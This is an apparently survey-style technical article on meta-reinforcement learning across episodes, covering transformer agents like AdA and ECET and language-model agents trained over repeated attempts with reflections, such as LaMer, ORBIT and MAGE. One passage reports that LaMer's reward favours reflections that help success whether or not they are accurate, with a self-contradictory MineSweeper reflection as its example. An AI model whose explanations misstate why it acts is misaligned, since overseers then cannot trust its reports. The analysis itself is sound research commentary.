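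According to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), it is standard practice to train a policy with memory on short sequences of a fixed length and then run it on whole episodes, because longer sequences take more time and can destabilize training. Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* that recurrent methods tend to respond mainly to recent steps, and therefore to the current episode rather than earlier ones.

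A *transformer* keeps a separate record of each step in its *context window*. To choose an action, it compares the current step with every stored one and takes a weighted average of their contents, with the largest weights on the closest matches. This operation, called *attention*, can directly retrieve a discovery made 1,000 steps ago, while a recurrent network has to preserve it through 1,000 updates. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length, and the transformer loses any step that falls outside the window. This limit also affects language-model agents. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) fits only three episodes per task into its context of 32,768 tokens, though it tests the agents on unseen types of tasks.

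### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) combined the RL² scheme with a transformer, and its largest version had 533 million parameters. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) still treat it as the end point of the line of work that began with MAML and RL².

AdA acts in a simulated 3D world, which it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules that make some objects vanish and others appear when certain conditions are met. The agent may not be able to see the rules. In one task, it must create the black cube by combining the right pair of objects, and combining the wrong pair destroys objects it needs. Experimenting can therefore ruin the current episode but still help the agent in the next.

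In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the training program draws a task and a number of episodes between one and six for each trial. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. At a reset, the objects return to their starting places and the agent faces a new random direction, but it keeps its memory. The agent also receives its last action and reward, the time left, and the number of episodes remaining. The discount factor is the same at every step, including across resets, so training can credit an action with reward from later episodes.

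The network stores its activations from the previous 300 steps. Activations in the higher layers contain information from further back, so six layers give a theoretical reach of 1,800 steps. This is enough to cover a five-episode trial, which lasts at most 1,500 steps, but scores on these trials kept rising when the team extended the reach to 4,200 steps. The team concludes that the network can more easily use stored activations directly than recover older information from them.

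The team also compared the transformer with two recurrent networks of the same total size, each with a different kind of memory. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but the one with attention over 64 of its own past states recovered most of the transformer's performance. Direct access to the past seems to matter more than the rest of the transformer design, although each result comes from a single training run.

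Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team tried two ways of selecting them. The first runs the agent ten times on each new task, and does the same with a policy that takes no action. It keeps the task only if doing nothing earns little, the agent doesn't already succeed too often, and the agent's scores vary. The second, *prioritised level replay*, keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. The team estimated this shortfall from the last episode only, so the archive favours tasks that remain difficult after the agent has had time to adapt. Both methods clearly beat random selection, and the archive did best in trials with many episodes.

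This selection complicates the comparison with a Bayes-optimal policy. The theory assumes a fixed task distribution, but here the distribution shifts toward harder tasks as the agent improves. So even a network that fully optimized its training objective would have a prior shaped by the selection, and that prior may not match the distribution of tasks in the original pool.

A transformer with 265 million parameters, trained from scratch, did much worse than one with 23 million. It overtook the 23-million-parameter transformer only when it spent the first 4 billion steps of training learning to imitate a smaller, already trained agent. With that start, larger networks scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of episodes in the trial.

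To measure adaptation, the team ran trials of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 episodes on 1,000 new tasks and recorded the reward in the last episode of each trial. More episodes raised this score on over 80 percent of the tasks, with the largest gain between one episode and two. In the black-cube task, AdA tried different combinations until one worked, then repeated it more efficiently. After eight episodes, AdA scored nearly as well as a version whose weights the team had trained further on the test tasks.

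Training on whole trials didn't make AdA worse at its first attempt. Given only one episode, it matched an agent that had trained on nothing but single-episode trials. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores also rose about as fast as those of 100 human players. (The players reported lag, so their absolute scores are less comparable.)

The rising scores show that AdA uses what it has learned, but not how much reward it gave up to learn it, because the score for a five-episode trial counts only the last episode. AdA was also given the number of episodes, so it could experiment in the early ones and still score well in the last.

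### AMAGO and the Efficient Cross-Episodic Transformer

*AMAGO* (2023), by Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, also feeds a transformer long sequences that span several episodes. It trains *off-policy*, meaning it can reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the agent. It also trains with several discount factors at once, and the higher ones give later episodes more weight.

Shala and colleagues set out to make such long memories cheaper. Their Efficient Cross-Episodic Transformer, or ECET, samples a short sequence of steps from each stored episode. One transformer summarizes each sequence separately, and a second combines the summaries into a description of the task. In the main setting, with 25 episodes and five steps from each, a single flat transformer would make 125² = 15,625 comparisons per layer. The two-level design needs 25 × 5² for the sequences and 25² for the summaries, or 1,250 in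 total. (The formula in the paper, E² + T² for E episodes of T steps, counts the work for only one of the sequences.)

The main test was Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks. In its ML10 and ML45 modes, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five new ones. After 50 million steps, ECET's success rate on the training tasks was over 80 percent in ML10 and over 60 percent in ML45, roughly 20 percent higher than the rates of the other methods, including AMAGO and RL². On the new tasks, its success rate was only about 35 percent in ML10 and 40 percent in ML45.

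ECET's results give less evidence of learning across episodes than its name suggests. When Shala and colleagues ran it for 50 episodes on each test task, its returns were high from the first episode and then stayed about level. They consider this a strength because the agent doesn't depend on experience of the task, but it also means the agent gained little from its earlier episodes. An episode in Meta-World lasts up to 500 steps, which may give the agent enough time to recognize the task without any memory of previous attempts.

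Results from TrMRL, another transformer in the comparison, support this reading. Its input covers only the five most recent steps, so shortly after a reset it contains nothing from the previous episode. TrMRL still succeeded over 80 percent of the time on new variations of a pushing task, as did ECET.

The training procedure may also discourage exploration that would help in later episodes. ECET's pseudocode collects one episode and calculates its returns and advantages before starting the next. Its value estimate takes only the current state as input. If the code works the same way, ECET keeps memory across resets but trains on episode return, because rewards from later episodes can't affect the training signal for earlier actions, either directly or through the value estimate.

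### Improving without training on trial return

An agent can even get better from one episode to the next without any training to maximize reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn many tasks separately. They recorded each learning process from its clumsy beginning to its more successful end. They then trained a transformer to predict every recorded action a from the history h before it, including earlier episodes, by minimizing

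$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right].$$

The objective contains the same log-probabilities as the policy gradient, but does not multiply each one by later reward. It uses rewards only as part of the history the transformer reads.

The transformer nevertheless improves at a new task while its weights stay fixed. In the recordings, the learner has just been updated on its recent failures, so its next actions tend to be a little better. To predict those actions well, the transformer has to reproduce the improvement. When it acts on its own, its context fills with its own attempts, and it predicts what a slightly more experienced learner would do next. Laskin and colleagues found that it even learned from less data than the algorithm it had imitated.

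Rising scores within a trial are therefore compatible with training on trial return, with training on episode return while memory carries over, and with plain imitation. To tell these apart, an experimenter could vary how useful information is. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0.6 and an unknown option that gives 1 or 0, an agent trained to imitate a learner that starts by picking at random will try the unknown option about half the time in the first episode, even if no second episode follows. An agent that optimizes trial return and knows how many episodes remain will try it only if it can use the result in a later episode.

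Agents trained by imitation still need their memory of earlier steps. The methods in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), including algorithm distillation, keep a rolling window of recent steps across resets. On two types of grid world, a model with a 200-step window scored lower than one with a 400-step window.

### More episodes than in training

AdA trained on trials of at most six episodes. In longer trials, it kept improving up to 13 episodes, but no further. Thirteen episodes of maximum length take 3,900 steps, more than twice the reach of its memory. The team then trained a new agent on trials of up to 24 episodes and extended its memory's reach to 7,200 steps. To save computation, a small recurrent network first summarized the sequence, and the transformer stored only every fourth step. The new agent kept adapting in trials of more than 30 minutes.

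The longer training trials mattered most. They improved performance in the later episodes even with the original memory, whereas storing every fourth step did not help without them. An agent apparently has to practise using old information before a longer memory helps.

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) found a much worse outcome than a plateau. They tested AMAGO-style agents that have to find a hidden goal while avoiding hidden hazards. A filter makes an action less likely if its predicted cost exceeds the safety budget for the episode. The agents train across episodes for reward, since actions are credited with reward from later episodes, but training cuts off predicted cost at each reset because the safety budget starts afresh there.

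The *dark room* in the table is a grid in which the agent sees only its own position. Point and Car are simulated robots. Cost measures contact with hazards.

| Environment | Episodes covered by the training context | Test episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | about 10 | 10 | 0.834 | 1.148 |
| Dark room | about 10 | 50 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
| Dark room | about 50 | 10 | 0.751 | 2.384 |
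| Dark room | about 50 | 50 | 0.980 | 0.617 |
| Point | about 20 | 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 |
| Point | about 20 | 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 |
| Car | about 20 | 20 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
| Car | about 20 | 50 | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| Car | about 20 | 100 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

In the dark room, the agent trained with the shorter context was ahead after ten episodes but far behind after 50. The test window was five times longer than its training window, so it could have declined simply because the input was longer.

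That explanation doesn't work for Point and Car. Their windows stayed at the trained length of 1,500 steps, and Car still lost almost all its return by episode 50. A more likely cause is that the window began to roll. After about 20 episodes, the agent's first attempts drop out of the window, leaving a history that starts in the middle of a trial. The agent may rarely or never have seen such a history in training. A poor episode also enters the window and influences the next one, so mistakes can compound.

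These results make AdA's plateau less reassuring, because they show that an agent run for more episodes than it was trained on can get worse, not just stop improving. The slight slowdown of Duan's maze agent in episodes three to five was an early, much milder case. The results don't show that AdA itself would have collapsed, since Kwon's networks were far smaller and the tasks were different.

ECET's returns stayed steady over 50 episodes, although its memory held only 25. But it hardly relied on earlier episodes, so losing them would lower its returns less. Its second transformer also treats the stored episodes as an unordered set, so dropping the first ones may not affect it.

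### Tasks outside the training distribution

The same program generated AdA's training tasks and its 1,000 test tasks, so the 80 percent figure measures generalization within a very broad distribution. The hand-made tasks differed more from the training tasks. AdA failed one that people could solve, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, something that almost never comes up in its training world. When the team filled AdA's first episode with a demonstration by another agent, its later scores rose. Early tests suggested that human demonstrations could not make up for gaps in the training tasks.

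Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores on new tasks, and it helped a larger network more than a smaller one.

Alver and Precup cited RL²'s failure on Meta-World even in the simplest mode, where only the positions of the object and goal change. Transformers now do well on at least the pushing and reaching tasks in that mode, though RL² was still unreliable at pushing in the comparison by Shala and colleagues. Entirely new tasks are still difficult. ECET closed a door in about 60 percent of attempts, but no method placed an object on a shelf in more than 12 percent. Newer methods are also not better on every task. At unlocking a door, ECET succeeded about 30 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for RL² and 60 percent for TrMRL.

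Kwon and colleagues made the shift between training and test tasks more systematic. They point out that an agent can often reach a held-out goal by interpolating between nearby training goals, so in their navigation tasks they trained mostly with goals and hazards near the centre of the map and tested with both near the edge. In the dark room, the agent with the safety filter averaged a return of 0.898 over 50 episodes, compared with 0.625 for the earlier method it builds on, and its cost was also lower.

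This fits the Bayesian account, in which evidence can move the agent's belief toward a task only if that task had nonzero probability in training. Edge positions were uncommon in training but apparently not absent, so evidence could still move the agent's belief toward them.

### Longer episodes

Lengthening each episode creates different problems from adding more episodes. A memory of 1,800 steps holds 24 episodes of 75 steps but only six of 300. Discounting also gives later episodes less weight when each episode is longer, so retraining on longer episodes can weaken the incentive to explore unless the discount changes too.

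Direct evidence is limited. When Duan's group used larger mazes, where runs took more than three times as long, the agent still benefited from its first run, but by a smaller percentage than in the small mazes. The larger mazes were also harder, so the longer runs may not explain the smaller benefit.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* reports that training on sequences shorter than the episodes tends to do little harm, and that lengthening them from 2 to 32 steps usually improved results only slightly. These results concern memory within a single episode, so an agent that needs to recall a discovery from the previous episode may suffer more from short training sequences.

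AdA's tests don't show whether the learned behaviour holds in longer episodes, because its episodes had the same range of lengths in training and testing. A clean experiment would extend only the time limit, keeping the task and the number of episodes fixed.

### The last episode, and memory that nobody clears

As the earlier bandit calculation showed, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes less willing to experiment as the end of a trial approaches. AdA receives the information it needs to do this, but the published scores don't show whether it does. Testing this would require comparing, for instance, its scores in the third episode of three-episode and 13-episode trials.

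The effect disappears if the agent never knows when the trial will end. Suppose that, in the two-option example, another episode follows each one with probability ρ. Trying the unknown option costs 0.1 now and gains 0.2 in every later episode, of which there are ρ/(1 − ρ) on average. Without further discounting, it pays if

$$-0.1+0.2\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}>0,\qquad\text{that is, if }\rho>\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

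The condition is the same in the first episode as in the fiftieth, because the expected number of remaining episodes never changes.

If users keep running a deployed agent without clearing its memory, it passes the point where its training trials ended. Training did nothing to make the memory left after the last episode useful for another one. An agent like AdA also needs to be given the number of episodes remaining. If users fix this number at one, the theory predicts that a well-trained agent will stop exploring for the benefit of later episodes. If they fix it at a high number, the agent may keep exploring as if it had plenty of time, and it will be in an unfamiliar situation because the count always fell during training.

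A change of task is also a problem if the agent keeps its memory. RL² clears the memory before each new task, so training gives the agent no reason to allow for such a change. Suppose a Bayesian player starts with a uniform prior over an arm's payout probability and sees 80 successes in 100 pulls. If the probability then drops to 0.2 but the player assumes it is constant, its estimate will take about another 100 pulls to fall to one half. A rolling window would help because it would eventually drop the outdated results.

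Clearing the memory after the trained number of episodes avoids these unfamiliar situations, but the agent then has to find everything out again. Training can instead include long trials and changing tasks. AdA kept adapting for longer after training on longer trials, and a network that Wang's group trained on drifting bandits learned to discount old results faster when payouts changed quickly.

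## How are language-model agents trained over several attempts at a task?

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation and writes its next action as text. Anything that stays in its context window when the environment resets serves as memory in the next attempt, so the designer doesn't have to build a special memory network. The model can also write advice for itself between attempts.

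Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple version of this in *Reflexion*. After a failed attempt, the model writes a *reflection*, a short text about what went wrong, and reads it during the next attempt. The weights stay fixed, so although the model has memory across attempts, it isn't trained to write reflections that help or to act so that it has something useful to reflect on.

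How well Reflexion works depends on the model and the task. Jiang and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. It solved 12.1 percent of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban within three attempts, compared with 12.9 percent for plain prompting. *MAGE* tested the same model with thinking switched on. Reflexion reached 39.1 percent on household tasks, compared with 23.4 percent for ReAct, which prompts the model to reason before each action. In a simulated web shop, both reached only 3.9 percent.

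### LaMer, step by step

LaMer, the method that Jiang and colleagues developed, trains the model on this loop of attempts and reflections. A trial has up to three attempts:

1. The model attempts the task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, the program shows it what it did, tells it that it failed, and asks it to identify its mistakes and write a concise new plan.
3. The environment returns to the same initial state, and the model tries again with the earlier transcripts and reflections in its context.

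Duan's group drew a new starting state for each episode, but LaMer restores the same one for each attempt at a task. A list of moves from one attempt, or the position of a mine the agent hit, can therefore be useful in the next.

Actions also get discounted credit for the returns of later attempts, and reflections get credit for the next attempt's reward. The reward is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure.

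Since a trial stops at the first success, it can contain only one reward. Let $p_k$ be the probability that attempt k succeeds if the earlier ones failed, and c the cross-episode discount. Leaving aside discounting within an attempt, the expected trial return is

$$J=10\,\big[\,p_1+c\,(1-p_1)\,p_2+c^2(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,p_3\,\big].$$

With c = 1, the objective is ten times the probability of succeeding within three attempts, and it doesn't matter which attempt succeeds. With c = 0, only the first attempt counts. At LaMer's default of 0.6, a success is worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. The objective therefore rewards an early first success rather than a large number of successes.

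The stopping rule can change which plan is best. Suppose an agent has two attempts. A direct plan succeeds with probability 0.4 each time. A probing plan succeeds with probability 0.1 on the first attempt, but what the agent learns raises its chance on the second to 0.8. Let a success be worth 1, discounted by a factor c on the second attempt. If the trial stops at a success, the direct plan is worth 0.4 + 0.24c and the probing plan 0.1 + 0.72c. Probing is better if c is above 0.625, so the direct plan is slightly better when c is 0.6. If the trial continued after a success and the agent could always repeat it, the values would be 0.4 + 0.64c and 0.1 + 0.82c, and the direct plan would be better for any c up to 1. Stopping makes probing more attractive here because an early success no longer leads to a second one.

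### What LaMer gained

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several standard reinforcement learning methods. The strongest of these was GiGPO, which scores each attempt relative to others at the same task and also compares actions taken in the same state. LaMer used GiGPO for its weight updates, so the main differences between the two were LaMer's memory and its assignment of credit across attempts. LaMer and the standard methods used the same number of attempts per update.

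The tests used three environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets in a 6-by-6 grid and can't pull a box out of a corner. MineSweeper has three hidden mines on a 6-by-6 board. In Webshop, the agent searches a simulated store for a product that fits a description. The last column of the table is calculated from the published success rates.

| Environment | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three | Second attempt succeeds after a failed first |
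|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | standard | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 3% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 17% |
| MineSweeper | standard | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 6% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 40% |
| Webshop | standard | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 5% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 52% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the gains for MineSweeper and Webshop.)

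Agents with standard training almost never recovered from a failure, while LaMer's agent recovered in about half of the Webshop tasks it had first failed. But the standard agents in this table had no memory of their earlier attempts. When Jiang's group gave them the transcripts and reflections during testing, their success within three attempts rose to 47.9 percent in Sokoban and 60.4 percent in MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 percent in Webshop. LaMer still led these agents by 8, 14 and 15 points, respectively. Memory alone therefore explains some of the gain in Sokoban and MineSweeper and none of it in Webshop.

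In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than standard training on the first attempt. Jiang's group interprets this as exploration that improves later attempts. Judged by LaMer's own objective, its success rates in MineSweeper are better than those of standard training at any cross-episode discount above about 0.36. However, a user who lets the agent try only once would be better off with the standard agent.

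LaMer's lower first-attempt scores could also result from less practice at first attempts. Each update uses 24 attempts per task. In standard training, all of these are first attempts, but in LaMer only 8 are. First-attempt scores don't always drop, however. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer raised first-attempt success in MineSweeper from 39.1 to 47.7 percent and success within three attempts from 42.2 to 65.6 percent. In Sokoban, it raised first-attempt success from 5.9 to 17.6 percent, but two further attempts added less than three points. Most of the Sokoban gain therefore came from better first attempts rather than from learning between attempts.

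Sokoban is also an unusual test of exploration because the agent sees the whole board from the start. A failed attempt can teach it only that a plan doesn't work, whereas in MineSweeper a failed attempt also reveals where a mine is. This may be why the agent recovered after a failure more than twice as often in MineSweeper.

Jiang's group also measured how varied the attempts were. They sampled several attempts at each task, grouped the identical ones, and calculated the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when attempts are spread over more action sequences. The untrained model's attempts varied most. Standard training reduced the variety sharply, and LaMer reduced it less. Variety makes retries more useful even if the agent learns nothing between them, because an agent that repeats the same moves from the same state will usually fail again. Higher entropy is therefore weaker evidence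 of deliberate exploration than behavior in a test such as the eleven-arm bandit, where one particular choice reveals the answer.

### Reflections, transcripts and discounts

LaMer's agent normally reads both the transcripts of its earlier attempts and its reflections on them. Jiang's group also trained versions that read only one or the other. The table shows success within three attempts.

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
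|---|---|---|---|
| transcripts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone worked best in all three environments, even though the model wrote them from transcripts and they add no observations. Jiang's group suggests that a short text gives the model more focused guidance. In Sokoban, the agent trained with transcripts alone scored more than nine points below an agent with standard training and no memory. Training across attempts can therefore lower performance if the model can't make good use of what it carries over.

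The reward encourages reflections that lead to success, whether or not they are accurate. In a MineSweeper example, a trained agent recommends a cell in its reflection because it is not next to any revealed cell, then describes it as next to a cell showing a 2. Only revealed cells show numbers, so these statements contradict each other. The reflections may therefore mislead a reader about why the agent acts as it does, even if they improve its results.

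The best cross-episode discount was 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 in MineSweeper. This is a little surprising, because Jiang's group compared the settings by success within three attempts, which is what the objective measures when the discount is 1. If training optimized each objective perfectly, no lower discount could do better. Lower discounts probably did better because returns from later attempts are noisy, so giving them less weight makes learning easier even though it changes the goal.

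LaMer also took about twice as long to train. Independent attempts can run in parallel, 24 at a time, but the second attempt of a trial can't start until the first has ended and the model has reflected on it.

### Harder puzzles and unfamiliar tasks

Both kinds of agent did worse when Jiang's group added boxes to Sokoban or mines to MineSweeper. LaMer still led by about 10 points at the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 points at the hardest MineSweeper setting.

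Another test used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. The agents trained on four types of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and were then tested on those and two new types. When the task was to cool an object, LaMer had a success rate of 81.0 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for standard training. When it was to find and place two objects, the rates were 50.2 and 36.0 percent. These gains are large, but the new chores share many steps with the old ones, since cooling a potato in the fridge is similar to heating it in the microwave. The comparison that gave the standard agents memory also didn't include ALFWorld, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on training across attempts.

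*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* tests transfer between less similar tasks. Its method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test games are a maze and Mastermind, where the player must find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

In ORBIT, every trial has three episodes, and the reward is the number of successes among them. An agent that finds a solution early can earn more reward by repeating it in later episodes. For each task, the program samples four trials, compares their success counts, and gives every word the model wrote in a trial the same credit. An exploratory move in the first episode therefore gets credit for a success in the third, but so does every pointless move in the first episode. A move in the third episode also gets credit for earlier successes it can't have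 influenced, which only adds noise.

The researchers compared ORBIT with reinforcement learning that used the same five games but rewarded single episodes. Both versions started from Qwen3-8B. The table shows success in the third episode.

| Test game | Untrained model | Trained on single episodes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Mastermind gives the clearer evidence. An agent has only three guesses per episode, so it needs the feedback from earlier episodes, and training on single episodes made the model slightly worse. In the maze, single-episode training produced more than two thirds of ORBIT's improvement over the untrained model. Since the trial continues after a success, these third-episode scores include tasks that the agent had already solved in an earlier episode.

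To measure exploration, the researchers counted how many new places an agent visited in the second episode after failing the first. The untrained model visited 1.64, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes visited 4.11, and ORBIT, which was trained on several episodes, visited 4.69. Training on several episodes increased exploration by this measure, but most of the rise came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

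Unlike LaMer, ORBIT doesn't ask for reflections and keeps only the transcripts. ORBIT reports that the model summarized its earlier failures on its own while reasoning about the next move. This might explain why transcripts were enough for ORBIT but worked so badly for LaMer in Sokoban. ORBIT's model had its thinking mode on, so it could write something like a reflection whenever it needed one, while LaMer's had thinking switched off. ORBIT's instructions also tell the model that the task stays the same and that it should use information from earlier episodes, so the behaviour doesn't come from the reward alone.

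Larger versions of ORBIT improved most in the third episode. First-episode success rose only modestly from 4 to 14 billion parameters, and at 14 billion it sometimes fell. The researchers suggest that larger models spend the early episodes gathering information. They trained for only 100 updates on five games, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold in longer training.

### Is it the credit or the practice?

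Training over several attempts gives the model practice at reading its earlier attempts and also gives its early actions credit for later rewards. Xiao and colleagues separate these two effects in an experiment where they train a model to answer the same question repeatedly with a search engine.

The agent is never told whether an answer was right, in training or in testing. It reflects on its search, answers again, and is scored on its last answer. In one version, the cross-episode discount was set to zero, so each attempt got credit only for its own answer, though the model still trained with its earlier attempts in context. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions fell from 46.0 to 43.8 percent.

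Search-R1, which trains on single attempts, scored 43.5 percent in the same comparison, so practice with memory seems to have helped very little without credit for later answers. However, the paper's main results list Search-R1's average on the same seven sets as 42.1 percent. With that baseline, practice accounts for 1.7 points of the gain, and credit for later answers accounts for 2.2.

The choice of training algorithm mattered even more. Xiao's group compares each answer with answers given at the same point in other trials on the same question, and adds up the differences over the remaining attempts. When they replaced this rule with PPO, a widely used algorithm that needs a separate value network, accuracy fell to 42.0 percent, even though the model still trained on several attempts. A comparison between two multi-attempt methods may therefore reflect how well each was optimized more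 than it reflects their objectives.

Leaving the first two attempts unrewarded, so that the agent could explore freely, raised accuracy on ASearcher from 41.3 to 43.2 percent but lowered it on the seven other datasets. On simpler questions, a good first answer may be the best preparation for a good last one, in which case not rewarding it only removes useful feedback.

In testing, the trained model kept improving when it had more than the three attempts it was trained on. Search-R1 improved only slightly when given the same reflection prompts.

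### MAGE: rewarding improvement

*MAGE* replaces the reward for each attempt with the improvement over the previous one. If $R_n$ is the total reward in attempt n, and $R_0=0$, then the new reward is

$$D_n=R_n-R_{n-1}.$$

Over a trial of three attempts, the undiscounted improvements add up to

$$(R_1-0)+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3.$$

When the improvements are summed, every reward except the last attempt's cancels out, so the objective as written belongs to the family from the fourth section in which only the last episode counts. Suppose a success gives 10 and a failure gives −10, as in MAGE. An agent that fails twice and then succeeds has improvements of −10, 0 and 20, while an agent that succeeds three times has improvements of 10, 0 and 0. Both sums are 10, so an agent gains nothing by failing on purpose in order to improve later or by avoiding early failures.

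MAGE credits actions using a different return, which discounts later attempts by 0.6. The printed formula also counts some improvements more than once, as the second section showed. The table gives the resulting weight of each attempt's reward in the credit for an action in the first attempt, ignoring discounting within attempts.

| Credit rule, discount 0.6 | First attempt's reward | Second attempt's reward | Third attempt's reward |
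|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| improvements, each counted once | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| improvements, as MAGE prints the formula | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 |

Each point of improvement in the second attempt raises the credit by 0.6, but it also makes the improvement in the third attempt smaller, which lowers the credit by 0.72. The second attempt's net weight is therefore negative, as it is at any discount above one half. If the code follows the formula, training slightly discourages first-attempt actions that help the second attempt without helping the third. Counting each improvement only once would fix this, and the third attempt would still matter relatively more than in LaMer.

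Subtracting the previous reward has no such effect on actions in the current attempt, because that reward is already fixed by then and works like a baseline.

MAGE also treats each game opponent as a task. The agent plays several rounds against one opponent whose strategy stays the same, and has to work out how to beat it. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the training opponents include a program that looks ahead by simulating possible games, others that follow fixed patterns, and one that plays randomly. The training program compares each result only with others against the same opponent, because in a mixed group, good play against a strong opponent can look worse than careless play against a weak one. Mixing opponents within a comparison group lowered the success rate from 67.2 to 54.7 percent.

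MAGE's main comparison used Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on. These are the scores at the end of the series of attempts:

| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Noughts and crosses | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

(Kuhn poker is a simple version of poker with three cards.)

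MAGE matched or beat the other methods in all five environments, but LaMer scored lower than plain GiGPO in three of them. That conflicts with the results of Jiang's group, who found LaMer 14 points ahead in the web shop. In another MAGE experiment, an agent trained with LaMer's kind of return improved by only about 0.8 points across attempts in the web shop, while Jiang's LaMer agent improved by more than 21. The two studies used different thinking modes, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. At the least, the benefit of LaMer's objective depends on details of the set-up.

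MAGE's success in the web shop rose from 66.4 percent on the first attempt to 100 percent by the fifth, but this rise doesn't by itself show that the agent learned from its failures. The paper describes its scores both as results of the final attempt and as the share of tasks solved at least once so far. By the second measure, an agent with no memory and a 66.4 percent chance on every try would reach 99.6 percent after five. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so plain retries would probably do worse than that, and GiGPO's agent did.

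The results against a much stronger search program in noughts and crosses are similarly ambiguous. MAGE's agent went from drawing 81.2 percent of games to drawing all of them, which is the best possible result against perfect play. But a sound defence works against every opponent, so the agent didn't need to identify the one it was facing.

### Reflections that end up in the weights

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats segments of a single reasoning trace as the episodes, rather than separate runs in an environment. The model works on a mathematical problem in one turn, and later segments can build on earlier ones. No environment responds between segments, so the model finds out about a wrong step only if it notices the mistake itself.

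In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use repeated attempts only during training. If the model does badly on a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward, much as in LaMer, but the first attempt receives only its own reward. The method therefore trains the model to write useful reflections but doesn't reward it for exploring on the first attempt.

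The training program then teaches the model to produce the successful second attempts from the original task description, with the reflection removed. After training, the model gets one attempt and writes no reflection. Its weights now store the lesson that RL² would keep in memory for one trial.

In a version of Sokoban that did not explain its rules or symbols, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a final reward of 0.87 with this method, but only 0.06 with ordinary reinforcement learning that used about the same amount of computation. A reward of 1 means that the model solves every puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gained less, reaching 0.20 with this method and 0.04 with ordinary reinforcement learning. On questions that required searching for several facts, the gains were at most 11 points. Shi's group attributes these smaller gains to more informative rewards and fewer unknown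 rules, which leave less for reflection to correct.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains a model on its own retrospections whether or not they lead to a successful retry. LaMer's reflection reward, by contrast, favours text that helped a later attempt.

A reflection can also help with tasks other than the one it describes. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) train one model, the *reflector*, to write instructions for another, the *actor*, whose weights never change. The reflector reads the actor's attempts at three or five tasks of the same type and rewrites the instructions. The actor then gets one attempt at each of several new tasks of that type.

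To compute the reflector's reward, the program reruns the old tasks with the new instructions and averages the actor's success. This reward is a practical substitute for success on future tasks, but it can favor instructions that give away the solution to one puzzle. The researchers therefore explicitly tell the reflector to write for future tasks. The reward also measures only the immediate effect of the new instructions, so the reflector has no incentive to suggest an experiment whose result would improve the instructions later.

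The researchers tested the reflector on types of task it hadn't seen in training, such as cooling an object in ALFWorld or reading one in the grid game MiniHack. The trained reflector beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. With five tasks per round, it raised the actor's success on two-object chores from 28.3 to 41.2 percent. It also kept finding better instructions after the fourth round, where its training data ended. Each result is the best of ten rounds, and the researchers chose that round using the same tasks whose scores they report. This inflates the scores of both reflectors but doesn't obviously favour the trained one.

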